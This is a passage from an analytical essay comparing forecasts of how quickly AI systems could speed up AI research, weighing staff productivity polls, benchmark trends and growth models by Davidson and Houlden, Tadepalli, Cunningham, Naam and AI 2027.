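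The second reason would apply even if everyone had answered correctly. In the 100-day cycle with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting, thinking 12 times faster shortens the cycle to 45 days, a speed-up of 2.2. A twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain for the company would be what Amdahl's law predicts if waiting were the bottleneck. Exaggerated answers or extra work of little value could produce the same difference. When tasks take almost no effort, people do many that they would previously have skipped. The polls are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

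In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Redwood Research raised similar questions about another survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, including what exactly Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering.

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved greatly, so the slowdown is out of date, but there is little reason to think people have become better at estimating.

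Newer trials are hard to run. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that many programmers refused to join a follow-up trial because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused probably benefit most from AI, so leaving them out makes its benefit look too small. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they spent on each task.

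Counting finished work avoids relying on opinions but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa argues, according to a summary in METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers have become more than twice as productive, which is well above no gain and far below a twelvefold one.

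### Public scores and everyday research

The public ECI shows less sign of a recent acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year. If AI labour had doubled the pace of the whole industry, the gap between these two rates should be much larger.

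One possible explanation is that the public scores leave out the newest models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks Anthropic's internal models rule out that reading. The public index also tracks whichever company is ahead, so one company can improve twice as fast for a while without moving the frontier much. AI could also be contributing even when the rise is steady, because progress could slow without it if ideas keep getting harder to find.

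The pace of progress can also double for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, almost the same increase that METR measured at Anthropic. At the start of 2025, AI systems wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so the earlier acceleration can't have come mainly from research done by AI. It coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. A new kind of training could have had a similar effect at Anthropic, so the evidence behind METR's 80% figure is important.

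OpenAI has published more direct evidence of what AI systems can do inside an AI company. In September it reported how often its systems succeeded each month, from January to July, at real research tasks of different lengths. Naam read the success rates as flat. He has since examined a November update with a longer series, and finds that the systems improved much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predicted.

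He calculated that OpenAI's models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after allowing for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Google's figure was about nine minutes. Estimates derived from benchmark scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, or 41 times as long.

Some of this difference arises because METR's benchmark measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who knows the project well might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a threefold or fourfold gap. Naam attributes much of the difference to the messiness of real work, since benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

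The OpenAI figures are good evidence that benchmark scores don't directly measure research ability, but weaker evidence that AI systems have stopped improving. Researchers probably give better systems harder work, so the success rate for one-hour tasks could stay constant even as the systems improve. A system can also be useful without finishing long tasks reliably, because a researcher can start ten attempts, discard the bad ones and correct the rest. METR's finding that AI assistance speeds up progress is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that AI systems often fail when they work alone.

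### Engineering without judgement

Kirgis and colleagues tested more independent research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and newer models may do better. But these failures fit the fourth row of the table, because the agents could build and run what they needed. If they fell short because they chose the wrong experiments or misunderstood the results, more chips would mainly have let them do more work of the same quality.

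A failure of judgement is a cognitive limit, not a physical one. A more intelligent model has to get around a shortage of chips by finding ways to use fewer of them. But if judgement is the bottleneck, a model with better judgement removes it directly, and progress could speed up suddenly on the same hardware. Slow real-world work today is therefore poor evidence that physical limits will keep it slow.

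The two kinds of limit can still be connected, because AI systems may have to learn research judgement from the outcomes of real projects, some of which take months.

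## How the assumptions produce different forecasts

Most forecasts of AI-driven AI progress use a version of the same growth equation. Their conclusions differ because their authors choose different numbers and leave out different inputs.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research. They put the probability of more than three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of his simulations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback from better AI to faster research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, and Naam thinks it is 5 to 10 times too weak. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario,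 is faster than most of these forecasts. In Davidson and Houlden's model, there is only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median case.

| Forecast | Returns to research | Experiment compute | Data | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, falling to 0 as software nears its limit | Fixed, but more thinking can always make up for it | Part of software progress | Training time, in one version of the model |
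| Tadepalli | Separate returns for efficiency (1.07) and capability (3.45) | Left out | Left out | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | *r* = 1 | Part of past research input, but not a future limit | Left out of the calculation | None |
| AI 2027 | Estimates of how long people would take without AI, more than *r* | A tenth of the compute slows a researcher by 40% | AI systems make most of their own | Months to develop a better way of learning |

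The last three columns concern physical limits. The returns column mainly concerns diminishing returns, although Davidson and Houlden also lower their *r* to allow for scarce compute. The date of automation is a separate matter. Davidson and Houlden's main simulation, for example, starts on the day AI systems take over the research, whenever that is.

### The initial jump

Davidson and Houlden assume that a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour. They also assume that its stock of chips stays fixed and that it never pauses to check that the new systems are safe or legal.

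Davidson and Houlden estimate the immediate speed-up in several ways. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and their guesses averaged 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to growth in compute. With compute fixed, software would therefore have to improve 10 times as fast to make overall progress 5 times faster. When researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, their answers implied that software would improve 28 times as fast.

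The growth equation gives a speed-up of 15. Thirty times as many researchers provide only 7.7 times as much labour (30^0.6), because they duplicate each other's work, while thinking 30 times faster multiplies labour by the full 30. Effective labour therefore rises by a factor of 231. Labour has half the weight in research and σ is 1, so research speeds up by the square root of 231.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress will initially become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They choose a fairly low median partly because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements already. Even so, this initial jump accounts for most of the median result. If software improves 8 times as fast for a year with no further speed-up, the company makes four years of overall progress in that year.

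Much therefore depends on how well thinking replaces experiments. The next table shows how the earlier result of 15 changes under other assumptions. An elasticity of 0.71 is close to the figure that researchers at Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, and Ho and Whitfill estimated the compute weight of two-thirds from OpenAI's budget.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | If compute has half the weight | If it has two-thirds |
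|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software 15 times faster, 7.6 years of overall progress in the first year | 6.1 times faster, 3.1 years |
| 0.71 | 4.3 times faster, 2.2 years | 2.4 times faster, 1.2 years |

This disagreement is entirely about a physical limit, and it is large enough to change whether the forecast is for three years of progress in the first year. Davidson and Houlden include all four speed-ups in their range, but they put the probability of a speed-up of 4.3 or lower at less than 30%.

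### How Davidson and Houlden set the returns

After the jump, the pace depends on *r*, the returns to research. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then adjust this figure five times.

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Image-recognition research | 1.4 |
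| Better models are worth more than extra copies | A gain in training efficiency can also buy a more capable model | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | Fine-tuning, scaffolds and better prompts | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | Researchers can't run ever more experiments | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing | Researchers can't look for easy discoveries at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Easy discoveries are already gone | Researchers will have made them before full automation | 1.2 |

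The reduction from 4 to 3 is smaller than their formula suggests. If compute has half the weight in research and has grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed should halve *r*, from 4 to 2. The remaining adjustments would then bring the final value to about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow after the initial jump. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the final value would be about 0.5.

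Davidson and Houlden base the smaller reduction on their view that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have not been able to keep increasing the number of experiments of this size. Past progress therefore didn't depend on running more of them, and AI systems could continue that progress without doing so. They add that experiments limit improvements made after pretraining much less.

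However, this reasoning fits poorly with the assumption that σ is 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of about zero for near-frontier experiments, though this estimate is unreliable. A forecaster who thinks only large experiments matter should probably expect a smaller initial jump.

The other adjustments mostly concern diminishing returns, and some are guesses. For example, doubling *r* because better models are worth more than extra copies relies on toy experiments with small models and on studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden allow *r* to be three times higher or lower than 1.2, which gives about a 60% probability that progress accelerates at first.

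### The distance to the limit

Davidson and Houlden put the limit on software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers. They use the same comparison with human learning as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, but assume that training the automated researchers takes 10^28 calculations instead of 10^29. People would then learn 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude, more efficiently than the automated researchers. Davidson and Houlden widen this estimate to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

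Davidson and Houlden then add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain's efficiency. The largest possible gain, 10 to 100,000 times, rests on the idea that people have far too little experience for the number of connections in their brains. A system with fewer connections and more experience might learn as much with less computing. Other gains could come from spending all of one's time on relevant material, from better teaching, and from learning methods that don't have to work in living tissue. Together, these gains could reach 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lower the upper limit to ten because they suspect they have counted some gains twice.

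The limit affects progress before software reaches it. In the model, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress starts to slow down. Getting ten years of progress in one year requires a distant limit and an *r* that stays high for a long time. Davidson and Houlden think this is possible but unlikely. They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

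They stress that the assumed decline in *r* could be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software had nearly reached its limit, or they might collapse much earlier because further improvements needed huge experiments. In the second case, a physical limit would look like diminishing returns.

### Why training time hardly changes their result

In the main version of the model, AI systems benefit from each improvement immediately. Another version includes the time it takes to train new models from scratch. In that version, whenever the pace of progress doubles, the length of a training run has to halve, which uses up one doubling of software. If five doublings of software would otherwise have doubled the pace, this version requires six.

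The probability of three years of progress in one year stays at 57%, and the probability of ten years of progress in one goes from 18% to 19%, which is not a meaningful difference. The results change so little partly because the delay affects later acceleration, while much of the progress comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate of the jump already accounts for training time, but none of the methods they describe measures training time separately. If training took longer than they assume, the first year would bring less progress.

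Their result is compatible with Ord's argument about generation time, because making three or even ten years of progress in one year requires only a few quick cycles or large gains from each cycle.

Gradual automation has a larger effect. In a version of the simulation where AI speeds up research more and more over five years while compute keeps growing, the probability of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think the probability is higher because this version starts earlier, at a point where they assume returns are higher and the limit is further away.

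### Scarce experiments in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, estimated the effect of scarce compute partly by interviewing AI researchers. According to Davidson and Houlden, the researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

This answer implies that compute matters much less than budgets suggest. Suppose σ is 1 and compute has a weight of *α*. A researcher with a tenth of the compute then works at 10^(−*α*) times the normal pace, which equals 0.6 when *α* is 0.22. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of two-thirds for *α* would imply a slowdown of 78%.

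The two figures may describe different situations. A researcher who loses 90% of her compute can drop her least useful experiments and run smaller versions of the rest. An automated workforce 900 times as large would leave each researcher with 1/900 of the compute, and many of the experiments they then had to cut might be essential. If the 40% slowdown applied to each tenfold cut, each researcher would work at 22% of the normal pace, and together they would do about 200 times as much work. With some additional assumptions, the interviews led to an estimated 21-fold speed-up in software progress.

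The scenario's forecasters also listed ways to get more from the same chips, including smaller experiments, better priorities, better designs and less wasted compute. They estimated that AI systems as good as the best human programmers would make progress 5 times faster, and that systems better than the best human researchers would make it 417 times faster.

A 417-fold speed-up is impossible in the usual formula if σ is much below 1. With equal weights and a σ of 0.83, even unlimited labour makes research only 32 times faster. But that formula treats a better researcher as equivalent to more researchers. If better judgement makes each experiment more informative, it raises the maximum speed-up just as running more experiments would. AI 2027 thus relies on better judgement to overcome a physical limit, and there is little direct evidence of how far judgement can do this.

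AI 2027 also makes optimistic assumptions about data. In Transformer's description of this kind of scenario, AI systems first automate their own research. Within a few months, they produce their own training data and practice environments and develop a way of learning as efficient as a person's. After that, they need only a little human data or real-world use to check that the method works. Davidson and Houlden count better data as part of software progress, but warn that producing it could take a significant amount of compute that past progress didn't require.

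### Tadepalli's two conditions

In most growth models, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model divides research into tasks and distinguishes between capability, the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency, how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do a vast amount of work on some tasks while a fixed number of people struggle with the rest. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same computing power over all of them.

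The condition for efficiency is the usual one:

growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input > 1.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies, his measure of research input, grows about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace of progress.

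The condition for capability is

*k* × *s* × *h* / ((1 − σ) × *g*) > 1,

where *h* is the growth rate of METR's time horizon, *s* is the share of that growth that comes from software, and *g* is the growth rate of research input. The number *k* describes how many research tasks are long. With Tadepalli's estimate of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI systems take over 60% of the work that people still do. Here, σ measures how well work on one research task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The result is 3.45, well above 1. Even if σ were zero, it would be about 1.3.

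He then draws each input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and an explosion follows | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident in his finding that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all the other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth lead to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

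Estimates of diminishing returns are uncertain, and small changes in the data can change the forecast. If research input had tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, Tadepalli's ratio for efficiency would be 0.84 instead of 1.07, which is too low for an intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli's result doesn't account for experiments, because he leaves experiment compute out of his model. If experiment compute has half the weight in research, σ between thinking and experiments is 1, and better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, the efficiency ratio has to exceed 2 instead of 1. Judging by the range Tadepalli reports, the ratio exceeds 2 in fewer than a tenth of his simulations. A single assumption about a physical limit can therefore matter more than all the inputs he varies.

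Another weakness is that Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on METR's benchmark, where time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Naam thinks progress has been much slower on OpenAI's real research tasks. With the other inputs unchanged, Tadepalli's condition for capability would not be met if time horizons for real research took more than about 15 months to double.

### What one more point has to achieve

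Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small improvement in AI has to speed up research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiply three numbers:

- the returns to research, *r*, which they set at 1;
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, which they don't know;
- the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which they put at 6.5.

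The product has to exceed 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. At 15% a point, that roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again if *r* is 1.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with experience, using the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude in Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

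The next table shows the strength of the feedback with other values. Above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | If *r* is 0.5 | If *r* is 1 | If *r* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2-fold | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 12-fold | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With a fourfold gain, the conclusion changes once *r* exceeds about 1.8, which is within the range of published estimates. The conclusion depends just as much on how many ECI points better algorithms add. If doubling efficiency added 7 points instead of 4.5, the threshold would fall to 10% a point, only slightly above the estimated 9%. If it added fewer than 3, the threshold would rise to about 25%.

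With an *r* of 1, research effort would have to rise about twelvefold over the 16 points. The twelvefold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, even if accurate, wouldn't show that the company has reached this threshold. The internal model behind that gain is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more than 16 points. Over 25 points, for example, it would be only about 10% a point.

Research effort also rises less than staff productivity, because research needs experiments too. If labour has a one-third weight and σ is 1, making staff four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6. The feedback strength is then 0.2 instead of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues mention this problem but don't correct for it, which biases their calculation towards acceleration.

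However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first eight points brought no gain and the last eight brought all of it, the recent rate would be about 17% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. In one Anthropic comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They therefore conclude that progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but could in the near future.

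### Naam's gap of five to ten times

Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He bases this on a model of the whole loop, in which more capable AI speeds up research, which in turn produces more capable AI. He writes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that improving AI has diminishing returns "at every step", even when AI systems do all the research and write all the code.

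Noah Smith's summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, explains two of the ways gains shrink. Each increase in AI capability should speed up research less than the last, and each further acceleration should take exponentially more compute and money. These losses compound. If each of three steps passed on only half of a gain, an eighth would remain.

Naam's gap is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues find. At 9% per point, the feedback would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger to reach their threshold. But their figures can produce a gap similar to Naam's if staff productivity rises fourfold and labour has a one-third weight in research. The feedback would then have to be about five times stronger.

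This shows that a gap of this size can come either from ideas getting harder to find or from a shortage of experiments. It doesn't confirm Naam's estimate, since both calculations depend on uncertain numbers. More chips would help close the gap if it comes from a shortage of experiments, whereas Naam thinks a runaway explosion would take a major conceptual breakthrough. He accepts that he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI progress.

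### Forecasts with a date

Naam also doubts that AI systems will soon do research without people. AI 2027 forecast that by July 2026 leading systems would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Naam calculated a figure of about 15 minutes from OpenAI's records. He also points to an Anthropic chart on which AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously. The tasks aren't the same as those in the forecast, but the evidence counts against an early date for full automation. It doesn't show how fast progress would be afterwards.

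Other forecasters expect automation sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

They also cite a METR pilot study from August 2025, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times faster by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, growing three times faster means a thousandfold increase in one year, the same as Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress.

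The 20% and 8% are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's figure of about 60%, which applies only after AI systems can do all AI research. Someone who accepted that figure could give a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20% chance if they thought there was a one-in-three chance of full automation in time. An 8% chance would imply about a 13% chance of automation in time. If Clark's automated system were as capable as the one Davidson and Houlden assume, his 60% chance of automation would imply about a 36% chance of the acceleration. People who agreed about physical limits and diminishing returns could therefore give answers from 8% to 36% because they disagreed about when full automation would arrive.

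These comparisons are approximate, since a threefold acceleration could also happen with partial automation or faster growth in compute. The median answers also don't show how much the forecasters worried about experiments, diminishing returns or the date. The forecasters answered more than a year before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so they might answer differently now.
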